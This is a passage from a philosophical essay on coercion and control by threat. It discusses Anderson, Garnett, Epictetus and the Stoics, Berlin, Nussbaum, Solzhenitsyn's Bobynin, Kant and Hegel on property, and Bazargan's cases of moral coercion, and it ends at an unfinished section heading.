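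Anderson also thinks the pressure approach takes the difference in power for granted. In one of his examples, Smith demands $50 from Jones and threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer if he refuses. On Nozick's account, Smith coerces Jones if Jones believes him and pays to protect the car. Anderson asks why Jones doesn't put the car in a garage, call the police or threaten to do something equally bad to Smith. He also asks what Smith would gain by smashing the car after Jones had refused. The answers affect how likely Smith is to carry out the threat, so the *p* in the compliance condition should depend on what each man can do to the other, as well as on how easily Jones is frightened. If Jones could protect the car easily and paid anyway, Anderson would hesitate to say that Smith had coerced him.

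A robber has an advantage over Smith because he can take what he demands by force. A gunman who shoots the woman can take her purse, so he has a reason to carry out his threat and she has a reason to believe it. Even a bluffer with a toy gun relies on what other gunmen have done. Anderson compares him to a free rider, because his threat would frighten nobody if armed robbers never fired.

Power of this kind also depends less on what the victim wants. A private association can fine its members far more than a city charges for bad parking, but the fine works only on people who want to remain members. A driver who ignores his parking fines faces rising penalties, and eventually the state can stop him from doing most things, "more or less without regard to" what he wants.

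Anderson concludes that someone who can block nearly everything a person might do can make obedience necessary for whatever else she wants. Suppose a composer cares only about finishing a symphony, and wouldn't mind losing her money, her friends or the use of her legs. She still can't write it down if a jailer keeps her in chains. The jailer doesn't need to know about the symphony, because the chains would probably stop her from doing anything she wanted to do. The argument for necessity is stronger with the jailer than with the gunman, because it applies even to people with very strange values, provided that they need to act in the world to pursue them.

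Anderson goes further and treats the pressure on the victim's will as a mere by-product of coercion. That seems wrong for threats. The threat of prison moves the composer only because she wants to finish something. If she wanted nothing, she would be as content in a cell as anywhere else. Power also can't explain why the lover gives up his religion. His partner has no weapon and can't lock him up, and if he stopped loving her she would have no hold over him. Anderson might well deny that she coerces him, but she does get him to leave his community by threatening what he values.

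### Being stopped and being made to act

An agent with no values would be immune to control by threat, but others could still control it by force. Handcuffs restrain even a person who wants nothing. If the woman doesn't mind dying and refuses to give up her purse, the gunman can shoot her and take it without getting her to do anything.

However, force is usually a bad way to get people to do anything in particular, though it is good for stopping them from doing things. The philosopher H. J. McCloskey, whom Anderson quotes, observed that a person under physical force doesn't act, because things only happen to her. If the gunman wanted her bank card number and she had never written it down, he would gain nothing by shooting her. He would need her to tell him, so he would have to find something she cared about, or at least something she couldn't bear.

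In some cases a threat achieves only what force would have achieved anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bouncer who tells a customer to leave a bar and can carry her out if she refuses. She may walk out because she cares about her dignity, but she will end up outside either way, so her caring affects only how she leaves.

Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, treats being prevented and being coerced as two different ways of losing freedom. Nothing stops the woman from handing over her purse, so she is free to do it, but she doesn't do it freely. Thomas Hobbes would have said that the gunman takes away none of her liberty, because she can still keep the purse and be shot. More recent philosophers in Hobbes's tradition reply that the gunman does prevent something, because she can no longer both keep the purse and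 walk home unharmed, as she could a minute earlier.

Garnett accepts this but doesn't think it covers everything a victim of coercion loses. He imagines that A puts a chip in B's heart and carries a remote control that can kill B instantly. B obeys A's every whim for five years. Then the chip breaks without anyone noticing, and B goes on obeying for another five. During the second five years B could disobey and come to no harm, so A no longer prevents anything. But B still obeys for fear of death, so Garnett concludes that B is as much under A's will as before.

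Garnett answers the objection that B's ignorance now prevents B from disobeying by arguing that B could easily cure it by disobeying once. B is like a kidnapped woman who never tries the door of her shed because she wrongly believes it is locked. In the second five years, A's control rests entirely on B's mistaken belief and B's wish to live. If B had stopped minding death, A could no longer have made B do anything. A could still have killed B while the chip worked, but after it broke B could have walked away.

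In another of Garnett's cases, A secretly puts a chip in B's brain. The chip lets A strengthen or weaken B's motives, so when B is 99 per cent likely to choose one thing, A can make B 99 per cent likely to choose another. Garnett argues that A doesn't prevent B from choosing the first thing, just as preferring apples doesn't prevent anyone from taking an orange. A makes no threat either, but B does what A wants, and A hasn't persuaded B with reasons, as a friend might.

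The brain chip doesn't depend on what B already cares about, because A can use it to give B whatever motive A needs. Even a person who had trained herself to want nothing that others could threaten would have no protection against it, since A could begin by making her afraid to die.

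## A Stoic facing a tyrant

Someone who wants to be safe from gunmen could try to stop wanting anything a gunman can take. Epictetus recommends this in *The Handbook*, in a passage that may also be the oldest clear statement of the problem. He writes that a person's master is anyone "able to confer or remove whatever that man seeks or shuns". Whoever wants to be free must therefore seek and shun nothing that depends on others, "else he must necessarily be a slave".

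So he accepts the argument for necessity as it applies to people who want what others control, but he denies that anyone has to want such things. According to the *Broadview Introduction to Philosophy*, he was born a slave in about 55 CE in what is now Turkey and grew up in Rome, in the household of a rich freedman named Epaphroditus. He later taught philosophy as a Stoic, in a school that was by then about four centuries old. The Stoics held that only good character is good and only bad character is bad. They called everything else, including health, money and life itself, *indifferent*.

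### Whom people are afraid of

In a talk on freedom, which George Long translated in *The Discourses of Epictetus, with the Encheridion and Fragments*, Epictetus tells a man who has twice been consul that he is a slave. The man indignantly asks who could compel him except Caesar, the lord of everyone. Epictetus answers that the man has just admitted to having one master, and argues that he has many more. He says that people fear death, banishment, prison, disgrace and the loss of their property, rather than Caesar himself, and that they love the offices Caesar hands out, so anyone with power over these things is their master too.

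Some of these masters have no soldiers. Epictetus cites Thrasonides, a veteran in a comedy by Menander, who complains that a worthless girl has enslaved him, though no enemy ever did. He weeps and sends her presents, much as Garnett's lover pleads with his partner. Epictetus also describes a slave who thinks he will be happy once he is free. When he is freed, he has nowhere to eat and flatters somebody for his supper. Then he gets some money and falls in love. After that he wants the gold ring of a Roman knight, and later a seat in the Senate. Each new want gives somebody else power over him.

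*Of the right treatment of tyrants*, another of the talks, is more about office and reputation than about tyrants, as the US Naval Academy's *Epictetus's Discourses with Running Commentary* points out. It tells how Epaphroditus sold a shoemaker called Felicio as good for nothing. A courtier bought Felicio, who became Caesar's shoemaker, and Epaphroditus was soon asking after "good Felicio" and consulting him on business. Felicio hadn't threatened anyone, which fits the *Handbook*'s definition of a master, since a man who can confer things doesn't need threats.

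### "I will cut your head off"

The tyrant in that talk says that everyone shows him regard. Epictetus replies that he shows regard for his desk, which he washes and wipes. When the tyrant says that he can take off his head, Epictetus agrees, and says he had forgotten that one should show a tyrant the regard one shows a fever, which has its own altar at Rome. In the opening talk of the *Discourses*, he answers a threat of chains with "You may fetter my leg, but my will not even Zeus himself can overpower." To the threat of beheading, he replies by asking when he ever claimed that his head was the only one that could not be cut off.

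Epictetus gives the argument behind the jokes in his talk on freedom. He asks a pupil whether anyone can make him assent to something he thinks false. The pupil says no, and the man in Avicenna's fire would agree. Epictetus then asks whether anyone can force him to move towards something he doesn't choose. The pupil says yes, by threatening him with death or chains. But he agrees that if he despised death and chains, he would no longer pay any attention to the person threatening him.

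In the compliance condition, the pupil has set *h*, the size of the harm, to zero. Suppose a tyrant threatens to break a man's leg unless he informs on a friend. If the man doesn't mind about his leg, *p* × *h* is zero whatever the probability *p* that the tyrant carries out the threat. The tyrant can raise *p* by breaking a neighbour's leg to show that he means it, but the product is still zero.

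Epictetus also changes the other side of the inequality. He counts betraying a friend and flattering a tyrant among the few things that are bad, so *c*, the loss from complying, is as large as it could be. He imagines a student whom a tyrant has summoned to say something shameful, and who asks for time to consider. Epictetus mocks him, because nobody considers whether black things are white, and someone who really believed that base acts are bad and that death is not would have nothing to weigh up. By hesitating, the student shows that he believes the opposite.

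Socrates is the Stoic model for facing a tyrant. The Thirty, who ruled Athens for some months after its defeat by Sparta, sent him to arrest a man named Leon, whom they meant to execute. Socrates knew he might die for refusing, but he refused without deliberating. Epictetus says Socrates wanted to preserve his fidelity and his honourable character, which nobody else could attack. So the Stoic, unlike a practical tortoise, has a value and acts on it, but only he can damage what he values.

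### Aiming without needing to hit

A person who valued only good conduct might seem to have very little to do. He can be honest or brave only by doing particular things, such as paying a debt or defending a city, and it is hard to see why he would bother if money and cities are neither good nor bad.

The Stoics answered that some indifferent things are worth choosing over others. Health doesn't make a life good, but it is natural to choose it over illness when nothing more important is at stake, so they called it a *preferred* indifferent. Aristo of Chios, an early Stoic, disagreed and held that indifferent things are all alike. Cicero reports the objection to him in *On Ends*, which was that wisdom would then have no function, because there would be nothing to choose between. Epictetus sides with the majority. In a passage from *The Golden Sayings of Epictetus*, someone asks whether life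 is preferable to death and pleasure to pain, and the answer is yes. The questioner then says that he will lose his head unless he acts in one of Nero's shows. The reply is that he is welcome to act, "But for my part I will not act."

Stoics also attached a condition to what they preferred. Seneca, Nero's tutor, describes a wise man who means to sail unless something prevents him. This is wanting *with reservation*. If a storm closes the harbour, he hasn't failed to get what he wanted, because his wish to sail was conditional.

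One example is Epictetus's story about Paconius Agrippinus, a Roman whom the Senate tried under Nero. When Agrippinus heard that the trial was under way, he said he hoped it would turn out well, but it was the hour when he usually exercised and took a cold bath, so he went and did that. When he was told that he had been condemned, he asked whether it was to exile or death, and the answer was exile. He asked about his property and learned that he could keep it. Then he proposed going to Aricia, about twenty miles away, for dinner. His question about the property shows that outcomes meant something to him.

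Cicero's *On Ends* has the standard illustration. An archer does everything he can to hit a target, but his end is to do everything he can. Hitting the target is something for him to select, and he succeeds even if a gust of wind takes the arrow after a perfect shot. Plutarch, who disliked the Stoics, thought this was absurd, because an archer aims well in order to hit something. But people do something similar when they play games. A tennis player may try very hard to win a point she won't think about an hour later.

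The archer still acts on what he expects to happen. He watches the target and moves his bow if it moves, but he doesn't feel a loss when he misses. May asked whether something could be important to a person without that sense of loss, and the archer is probably what such a person would be like.

Threats can still influence an archer. If the gunman threatens him, he hands over the $200, because his purse and his life are both indifferent, life is preferred, and there is nothing shameful about giving up the money. He is perhaps calmer than the woman was, but he acts for the same reason. Epictetus gives much the same advice. He says one should treat one's body like a loaded donkey. If a soldier requisitions the donkey, one should let it go, because resisting would mean getting a beating and losing the donkey anyway. This is an ordinary calculation that gives some weight to the beating, and Brixel's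 Stoic slave made the same one about the chamber pot.

So *h* isn't quite zero for a Stoic who prefers some things to others. He ranks these preferences below good conduct, so they affect his choice only when his options are morally equal. A threat can get him to do anything he sees nothing wrong in doing, but nothing else. How well this protects him depends on what he thinks is wrong. Elsewhere in the *Discourses*, Epictetus says he would sooner lose his head than shave off his beard, which philosophers wore as a sign of their calling. But most of what rulers want from most people is taxes, labour and silence, and a threat could get all three from a Stoic who saw nothing shameful in them.

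### The inner citadel

Isaiah Berlin doesn't deny that the remedy works. In his Oxford lecture of 1958, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he describes a ruler whose frontiers are too long to defend, and who therefore shortens them. A tyrant threatens the man's property, his liberty and the people he loves. If he no longer cares about property or prison, and has killed his own natural affections, the tyrant "cannot bend him to his will". Berlin calls this a retreat to the inner citadel. (Epictetus uses the image the other way round. For him, the citadel inside a person is where the tyrants sit, and he wants to demolish it.)

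Berlin objects to calling the result freedom. A man with a wounded leg can heal the wound, or he can cut off the leg and train himself to want nothing that requires it. Either way the wound stops hurting, but without the leg he can't walk. If freedom were the ability to do what one wishes, people could become free by wishing for less, and a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want the life he had planned for them. Berlin concludes that this definition must be wrong.

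Epictetus can answer the point about conditioning by saying that the tyrant's subjects have come to want things that the tyrant supplies, so by the *Handbook*'s definition he is still their master. Berlin also calls the doctrine a form of sour grapes, like the fox who decides that he never wanted the fruit he can't reach. Here Epictetus appeals to people who did get what they wanted. A friend of Caesar, he says, sleeps badly, dines in terror of saying something foolish, and worries about losing his head. This is a good argument against seeking Caesar's friendship, but it doesn't show that health or children disappoint the people who have them.

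Some of the disagreement is about which loss matters. When the pupil complains that another man can stop him from walking, Epictetus replies that the man hinders only his body, as he might hinder a stone. This is hard to accept, and Hegel objected that for other people a man is his body. A sage in a cell has lost most of what Berlin means by liberty, but the jailer still can't make him denounce his friend. In Garnett's terms, the jailer has prevented the sage from doing many things without coercing him.

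Berlin adds that anyone who keeps destroying everything in himself that others could wound will end in suicide, because only the dead are completely secure. Epictetus partly accepts this. He approves of a remark by Diogenes, a philosopher who owned almost nothing, that the Persian king could no more enslave the Athenians than he could enslave fish, which die when caught. He also tells people who dislike the conditions of life that they can leave life. Suicide is not a counterexample to the argument for necessity, because a dead person holds no values. Readiness to die is different, because someone who is ready to die may live another forty years without obeying anyone.

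More seriously, the Stoic position assumes that nobody can directly change another person's will. *The Handbook* says that disease impedes the body but never the will, unless the will itself chooses. Delirium gives some reason to doubt this, and Garnett's brain chip would be a counterexample. The Stoic has a defence against threats but none against someone who can change what he wants without asking him.

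### Hotels and children

Epictetus tells his pupils to practise first on small things, such as an earthen pot or a cup, and then on a tunic, a little dog, a horse and a piece of land. After that come their own bodies, children, wives and brothers. *The Enchiridion*, or *Handbook*, tells a man whose child has died to say that he has returned the child. While he still has something, he should look after it as a traveller looks after a hotel.

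Even Epictetus's translators objected to this teaching. In a note on a passage about a man whose wife and children are starving, Long calls it absurd and unworthy of "the teacher's general good sense". Elizabeth Carter, who translated Epictetus in the eighteenth century, asked whether this was all the comfort one of the best philosophers could offer.

In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), which starts from the death of her mother, Martha Nussbaum agrees with the Stoics that grief includes a judgement that one has lost something very important to one's life that was never under one's control. The Stoics thought that all such judgements were false, so a person who reasoned well would not grieve. Nussbaum thinks that many of them are true. If her mother really did matter to her life in this way, then curing herself of grief would have meant being mistaken about what had happened.

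On this view, the remedy also destroys good things that can't exist without risk. A friend could die or leave, and a friendship that neither event could affect would be a different and poorer relationship. One of the epigraphs in George Harris's *Dignity and Vulnerability* (1997) comes from Nussbaum's earlier book *The Fragility of Goodness*: "The peculiar beauty of human excellence just is its vulnerability."

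Harris then attacks the idea, which he finds in the Stoics, Christianity and Kant, that a person's character gives way only if it was too weak. He focuses on what he calls integral breakdown, which is worse than pain. It is a collapse, such as deep depression or the loss of the will to live, that leaves somebody unable to function as an agent. He argues that people sometimes break down because of what is good in them. To show this, he needs to establish that an admirable trait can cause the breakdown and that removing the trait would damage the person's character more than the breakdown does.

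Harris compares diamonds with wine. People admire a diamond partly for its hardness. But if scientists made a liquid that tasted like Château Margaux and could never turn to vinegar, wine lovers wouldn't admire it as they admire wine, because being able to spoil is part of being wine. Courage is like the diamond, since a person can have any amount of it and more would always help. He thinks love is different. A mother disabled by grief for her child is no worse a person than she was before, and she is disabled by the same love that made her a good mother.

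The Stoics can reply to this. Epictetus doesn't tell anyone to neglect a child, and he thinks human beings are by nature made to do good and co-operate. He answers the charge of selfishness by saying that no rational creature can attain its own good without contributing to the common good. A father who can bear the death of one child is also better able to look after the others. Harris's appeal to what people admire on reflection wouldn't trouble the Stoics, who expected to disagree with most people. Epictetus quotes Cleanthes, an earlier head of the school, as saying that philosophers contradict common opinion but not reason.

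These replies defend how the Stoic father behaves, but they don't answer Nussbaum's point, because a hotel guest can behave perfectly without caring which hotel he is in. If she is right that the child matters, the father's calm depends on a false belief. The belief protects him from tyrants, but that is no evidence that it is true.

Harris's argument has less to do with control than it may seem to. If he is right, a good person can break, and a tyrant may be able to break her. But someone who can no longer function as an agent can't carry out orders, so a tyrant who wants to control her has to stop while she still has something to protect.

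### A prisoner with nothing left

Some people arrive at the Stoic's position without choosing it. Solzhenitsyn's *In the First Circle* describes a prison near Moscow where captive engineers are building a secret telephone for Stalin. One night Abakumov, the minister in charge, sends for a prisoner named Bobynin, who sits down without permission and blows his nose. Abakumov asks whether he sees any difference between the two of them, and Bobynin says he does: "you need me, but I don't need you".

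Abakumov replies that he can deal with Bobynin's sort too. Bobynin tells him that he can't. A bomb killed Bobynin's wife and child, and his parents are dead. All he owns is a handkerchief, and even his underwear belongs to the government. He is forty-two, has a sentence of twenty-five years, and has already done hard labour. Bobynin says Abakumov can shout at his colonels and generals because they have plenty to lose, but "when you've robbed a man of everything he's no longer in your power".

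Like the Stoic, Bobynin has brought *h* close to zero, but without giving up any of his values. Nothing suggests that he has stopped loving his wife and child. The minister can't control him by promising to spare them, because they are dead. A good enough offer could still control Bobynin, but he says the minister can't give him back his freedom because the minister has none himself.

But Bobynin exaggerates. A few minutes later he complains that most of the prisoners get no proper meat, that political prisoners see their relatives once a year, and that he needs his sleep. He regrets having turned down Abakumov's expensive cigarettes to make an impression. Abakumov could take away his sleep and his tobacco, and could certainly hurt him. Bobynin is protected partly because Abakumov needs the telephone and would suffer for any harm to the man building it, which keeps *p* low. A prisoner who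 had lost just as much but had no useful skill might be less bold.

The scene also shows that Abakumov gets unreliable promises from the people he can frighten. Just before this, he threatened three of his officials, and they promised to finish the telephone in a month, though one of them knew he was lying. Bobynin says it will take at least six months, and perhaps a year. Time's *The Writer as Russia's Conscience* finds a paradox running through the whole novel: in Stalin's Russia, only prisoners are free to be honest with one another. Abakumov needs an honest estimate more than obedience, and he can't get one by threatening people. He is frightened himself, because he has to report to Stalin within the hour.

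### Two ways to pay

Epictetus didn't claim to have escaped others' control. When someone asks whether he is free, he says he prays to be, but can't yet face his masters because he still values his poor body. He also acknowledged that tranquillity involves loss. In *The Handbook Encheiridion of Epictetus*, he advises a man whose oil has been spilt to tell himself that this is what tranquillity costs, and that "nothing is free".

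A strict Stoic would be a counterexample to the claim that every agent with values in a shared world is open to control by threat, because he values his own conduct and only he can spoil it. He doesn't fit the argument's first premise, that an agent values how some things in the world turn out. One could therefore restrict the claim to agents who do value outcomes. The restricted claim covers the archer, though he is open to control only as far as he can comply without doing wrong.

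Epictetus's own best example suggests that even this much safety may not require giving up one's attachments. He says that Socrates behaved at his trial like a man without a wife or children. But in Plato's account, Socrates tells the jury that he has three sons, two of them still young, and that he won't bring them into court to win pity. At the end he asks the jurors to correct his sons if they grow up caring more for money than for virtue. He seems to have cared how they turned out. If so, he didn't need to set *h* to zero, because he thought doing wrong was worse than anything his judges could do to him.

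The two routes differ in when the loss comes. Someone who trains himself out of his attachments gives them up in advance, and he will have done so for nothing if no tyrant ever comes. If he instead keeps them and refuses to do wrong, he loses nothing unless a tyrant carries out his threat, but then he suffers the whole loss.

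## An owner whose property can be seized

Epictetus advised anyone who wanted freedom to desire nothing that others could take away. Immanuel Kant and G. W. F. Hegel, German philosophers who based their theories of law on freedom, thought a free person has to claim things outside himself. If they are right, someone who follows Epictetus's advice gives up part of his freedom to protect the rest, and anyone who doesn't follow it will have something others can seize.

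### Kant's apple

In his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), also translated as *The Science of Right*, Kant recognizes freedom as the only right people have from birth. He defines it as "independence of the compulsory will of another".

Kant uses the example of an apple to ask how far a person's rights extend (quoted and explained in Hasan 2023, *The Body in Kant's Doctrine of Right*). If a stranger wrests an apple from a woman's hand, he wrongs her whether or not the apple is hers, because he interferes with her body, or in Kant's words with "what is internally mine (freedom)". If she puts the apple on a wall and walks away, a stranger who picks it up hasn't touched her, so he wrongs her only if the apple can belong to her while she isn't holding it. In the chapter *Private right*, Kant calls possessing an object without holding it *intelligible possession*. If she had no right to the apple on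 the wall, nothing that anyone did to it there could wrong her.

*Intelligible possession of objects of choice* (2011), a commentary on Kant, points out that the innate right to freedom doesn't supply this connection. Kant needs a further argument, which Hasan finds "enigmatic even by Kant's standards". In outline, the argument is that one person's ownership of a thing doesn't in principle restrict anyone else's rights, so nothing could justify forbidding ownership. One can reply that forbidding ownership wouldn't take away what belongs to anyone either.

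Even when a person is holding something in his hand, it isn't obvious where the person ends. Hasan discusses a 1967 Texas case about Emmit Fisher, a Black mathematician who worked for NASA. Fisher was queuing for a buffet lunch at a hotel when an employee tore the plate from his hand and said that the club could not serve a Negro. The employee didn't touch Fisher, and Fisher wasn't afraid of injury. The state's supreme court still called it battery, because a person's integrity includes whatever is in contact with his body. Hasan thinks this agrees with Kant, for whom the body that has rights is a person's agency at work, which may extend a little beyond the skin.

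Hasan uses Kant's distinction between choosing and wishing to connect bodies with property. A person can wish to fly but can't choose to, because choosing means setting out to bring something about with the means one has. Someone who chooses ice cream walks to the freezer and opens it. So anyone who makes choices needs a body, and most choices also need an object such as a freezer, which someone else can hold shut.

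### A will in a vineyard

In section 41 of his *Philosophy of Right* (1820), Hegel says that a person must give his freedom an external sphere. A person does this by putting his will into things, for example by ploughing a field or making a cup. Hegel thinks property matters mainly because an owner can find his own will in what he owns, as something real outside his head. He gives less weight to the needs that property meets, since animals also take what they need.

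Hegel observes that children often insist they wanted something first, but adults have to take possession in a way that others can recognize. In the lecture notes printed with *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1991), a later translation of the same book, he says that marking a thing gives others a sign that keeps them out. An owner therefore can't easily hide what he has. A fence round a vineyard discourages some thieves, but it could also help Schelling's threatener, who has to know what his adversary treasures.

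But the fence may mislead him, because people don't care about everything they own. If a man has forgotten that he owns a field, a neighbour who takes it over wrongs him, but nobody can control him by threatening it. A woman may also care desperately about a wood that belongs to the state. So Kant's and Hegel's claims about property are relevant to control by threat only when owners care about what they own, as they usually do.

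### Letting go of a cello

In section 90, Hegel argues that because an owner's will is in the thing he owns, others can take hold of his will there. They may use force on it through the thing, or they may coerce him by making him give something up or do something as a condition of keeping what he has. Someone who steals a musician's cello uses force. If he then tells her she can have it back once she has played at his wedding, he is trying to coerce her.

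Hegel partly retracts this in section 91. Others can bring a man's body and belongings under their power, he says, but they can't coerce his free will unless it "allows itself to be coerced" by failing to withdraw from the object that holds it, "or rather out of its idea of that object".

Hegel refers here to his introduction, where he describes two sides of the will. A human being can step back from anything he wants and give up everything, even his life, which Hegel thinks no animal can do. But he also has to choose something in particular to will anything at all. When he does, he knows that it is only one possibility and doesn't bind him. The same freedom appears in the rules of property. A thing is mine only as long as my will is in it, so I can abandon it or give it away.

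If this is right, having the cello doesn't in itself give the thief control over the musician. She would play at his wedding because she thinks of the cello as something she must get back. Once she stops thinking of it that way, he can no longer use it to make her play. This is close to Stoic withdrawal, except that she doesn't need to practise detachment on earthen pots beforehand and can love the cello until the thief telephones.

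Frankfurt would object that she can't stop loving it then either, just by deciding to, but Hegel may not need her to. She could refuse, lose the cello and grieve for it, and the thief would still have failed to make her play. But if playing at a wedding for an evening is much less bad for her than losing the cello, she has no obvious reason to refuse. Section 91 shows that control by threat always needs the victim's cooperation, because she is the one who has to do what the threatener wants. That isn't very reassuring, since robbers can still profit from victims who could refuse but don't.

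Hegel also sees that nobody can withdraw from everything and remain an agent. A will that holds back from every particular thing "wills only the abstract universal, and therefore wills nothing", so he concludes that it is not a will. The musician can give up her cello, and she could have given up her house if the thief had taken that instead, but it doesn't follow that she can give up everything at once and still have a will to protect from coercion. Hegel thought the urge to get rid of everything particular could also be dangerous. He blamed it for the French Revolution, in which, he wrote, the people abolished institutions they had just set up.

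### Free in chains

Like Epictetus, Hegel says in section 48 that he can withdraw into himself and treat his body as something external, and that "in chains I can still be free". But he adds that this withdrawal is an act of his own will, and that for other people he is in his body, so anyone who does violence to his body does violence to him. He calls it sophistry to claim that a person's soul is untouched when somebody maltreats his body.

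On this view, a jailer who chains a prisoner hasn't coerced the prisoner's will unless the prisoner has let him. But the prisoner isn't free as a person living among others, because they can only meet him through his body, which the jailer has locked up. The prisoner may take comfort from the first point, but the jailer can't use it in his own defence.

It also matters what the other person seizes. Hegel says that an attack on the body affects its owner immediately, because he feels it, whereas his will isn't present as directly in his property. He distinguishes murder and slavery, which injure the whole of a person's will, from crimes that injure only part of it. He thinks the Stoics missed such differences because they recognized only one virtue and one vice. A Stoic might answer that he was talking about what can spoil his character, and that neither slavery nor the theft of a cup can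 do that.

Hegel doesn't always keep his two verdicts apart. He condemns slavery, but in a lecture remark on section 57 he says that if someone is a slave, "his own will is responsible", and that the enslaved share the fault with those who enslave them. This would follow from section 91 only if a person who could have refused at the cost of his life were to blame for not refusing. That is hard to accept, because the woman with the purse could also have refused, and very few people would say that the robbery was partly her fault. Section 48 suggests a better answer. The enslaver can reach another person only through that person's body, and by seizing it he wrongs the person, whatever the person might have done inwardly.

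### Equal limits

Kant proposes to protect owners by limiting everyone in the same way, without asking owners to give up anything. He holds that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. A thief hinders his victim's freedom, so others may compel him to stop, since they are only hindering a hindrance to freedom. Kant compares this system to the physical law that action and reaction are equal, because people may compel others only as far as others may compel them. Hegel agrees that right includes a right to coerce, but he sees this coercion as a second act that cancels an earlier one.

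This compulsion doesn't have to change anyone's mind about what is right. Kant says that a creditor with a right to his money may use external compulsion to make the debtor pay, not just bring him to feel that reason obliges him to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Kant, some people follow their inclinations and aversions instead of duty, so the law has to use motives such as their aversion to punishment. Kant's remedy therefore relies on the thief's exposure to reduce the owner's, since the thief has a body and perhaps a house that he doesn't want a court to seize.

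Kant noticed a case in which this fails. A shipwrecked man pushes another man off a plank to save himself from drowning. Kant thinks this is wrong but says that no criminal law can sensibly punish it with death, because the threat of an uncertain death can't overcome the fear of a certain one. The compliance condition gives the same result. The man would lose his life if he obeyed the law. If he disobeyed, he would lose at most his life, with a probability below one, so *p* × *h* is less than *c* however much he wants to live.

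Someone also has to enforce property rights. An orchard owner could hire a strong neighbour to guard her apples, but he would guard whatever he thought was hers, and she would then depend on him. In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) uses Kant to explain why no such private arrangement is enough. On his reading, as a review in Jotwell summarizes it, a person's freedom to set purposes with her own body leads to the idea that she must also be able to make unowned things serve her purposes. Her rights to those things then need a public authority behind them. A private association has only the powers its members transfer to it, and Ripstein names three that no private person has or can give to someone else: changing everyone else's legal position, enforcing rights in the name of all, and settling a dispute for good. He reads Kant as arguing that these powers are still morally required.

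In a passage that the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2011) quotes and discusses, Kant concludes that an external thing can be mine or yours only in a civil society, where public law is backed by power. An owner may compel anyone who disputes his claim to a thing to enter such a society with him. Until then, his possession is only provisional.

The apple is just as easy to lift off the wall once the owner has a court that can order the thief to return it, but the thief now has a reason to expect trouble. She is less exposed if the court does its job, though it is unclear whether law could ever remove her exposure entirely.

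### Minds that need no freezer

Hegel writes as though every free will needed an external sphere, partly because he thinks an end that exists only in someone's head is defective until the will makes it real. This is plausible for the musician, who wants people to hear her play, but less so for someone who composes chess problems in her head and cares only that they are elegant. She has finished a problem once she has thought it through, so a jailer who confiscated her board and pencils would take nothing she needed.

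The jailer could still starve her, so she remains exposed, but only because thinking requires a living brain. If a mind without a body cared only about such problems, neither Kant's argument nor Hegel's would show that it needed anything others could seize. Hegel could say that it was not yet a person, but he would then be using "person" to mean a being that already has an external sphere. The argument from embodiment is much easier to defend as a claim about creatures who have bodies and want to do things with them.

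Kant's readers disagree about creatures who could act with their bodies but with nothing else. Ripstein, whom Hasan quotes on this, thinks the principles of right would apply to them. Hasan thinks there are no such beings, because people act by handling things, and in a world without things we wouldn't have a clear enough idea of an agent to discuss its rights. Their disagreement matters for the theory of property but hardly affects whether an agent is exposed to control by others, since someone could still restrain an agent who owned nothing, for example by tying a dancer's legs.

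An agent may need a kind of thing without needing any particular one. If the musician can hire a decent cello by Friday, the thief has very little hold over her. Hegel points out that things have a value that makes them comparable, which is why a court can often order compensation in place of the thing itself. The thief has more hold over the musician if he takes something irreplaceable, such as a cello that her father made. If he takes an ordinary cello, he has to keep every other cello away from her too, which requires the kind of power that Anderson's jailer has.

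### Stopping a concert

The theft of the cello stops the musician's concert, but it doesn't by itself decide how she spends the evening. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, drew a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that violence can prevent a person's limbs from carrying out the will's commands, but that nobody can be dragged along willingly. He also held that someone who acts from fear of violence still acts voluntarily. On this view, the thief frustrates the musician's will without changing it.

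The thief has to keep the cello in good condition if he wants to get her to play at his wedding. If he burns it, he harms her as much as he can with it, but he has nothing left to bargain with. She also has to want it back more than she minds playing for him.

She may mind a great deal. Hegel disliked theories of punishment based on threats because he thought they treated people like dogs threatened with a stick. He added that a threat "may rouse a man to demonstrate his freedom in spite of it". If the musician reacts this way, the thief will have spoiled her concert without getting music for his wedding.

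## A villain who holds hostages

A musician who defies a thief risks losing her cello. If he had seized fifty people from her audience instead, they would suffer for her defiance, and her courage would not protect them. Someone who fears nothing for herself may still care about other people, and anyone who can hurt them can use that concern to control her.

*Moral Coercion* (Bazargan 2014) describes a villain who has taken fifty innocent hostages. She will kill them unless a passer-by kills another innocent person, against whom she has an irrational grudge. The passer-by can walk away unharmed. He has a reason to kill that person only because he thinks fifty deaths are worse than one.

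In the compliance condition, *h* is now the fifty deaths, and *c* is the one death plus how much he minds doing the killing himself. Being ready to die changes neither number. Abakumov might have had more success with Bobynin, who had already lost his own family, if he had threatened the other engineers.

### Using someone's morals

Bazargan calls this *moral coercion*. The villain wants the victim to do or allow a harm to other people. She deliberately makes it impossible for the victim to prevent both that harm and a greater one to others, so that the victim will have a moral reason to do or allow the lesser harm.

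The villain doesn't have to make a threat. In a second case, she wants to kill her enemy and knows that a bystander will shoot her if she tries. She grabs three children and holds them in front of her, so he can only stop her by shooting through them. In a third case, thirty children have wandered into a dead end. The villain throws a bomb at them from a rooftop, guessing that a passer-by will pick it up and throw it in the only direction that saves them, towards her enemy.

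Schelling's threatener had to tell his adversary what would prevent the harm, but the villain on the roof doesn't have to tell the passer-by, because anyone can see what will save the children. He may never learn that she exists, and could think the bomb fell by accident. She can determine what he does without communicating with him, though she still has to predict what he cares about.

Bazargan argues that in all these cases the villain "hacks" the victim's aims, meaning that she puts him in a position where he would achieve them better if he didn't have them. The passer-by wants innocent people to live. If the villain had thought he didn't care, she would have had no reason to throw a bomb at thirty children. Likewise, blackmailing an adulterer would be pointless if he didn't want to keep his affair secret.

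Bazargan thinks moral coercion can leave a person less free to refuse than a gunman's threat does. The woman with the purse is morally free to keep it, even if that is foolish, because the life she risks is her own. But if the reasons for saving the fifty hostages are decisive, the passer-by can't refuse the villain without doing wrong.

A threat can also control someone through bad moral beliefs. Bazargan imagines a racist who believes that morality requires the extermination of a certain race. A member of that race is about to drown in a flood, and only she can save him. Another man threatens to devote his life to charity for that race unless she saves him. She does, to prevent what she sees as a greater evil. Bazargan doesn't think the threat wrongs her, since she had a duty to rescue the man anyway, but it still controls her, and it works because she acts on principle.

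### Who is responsible

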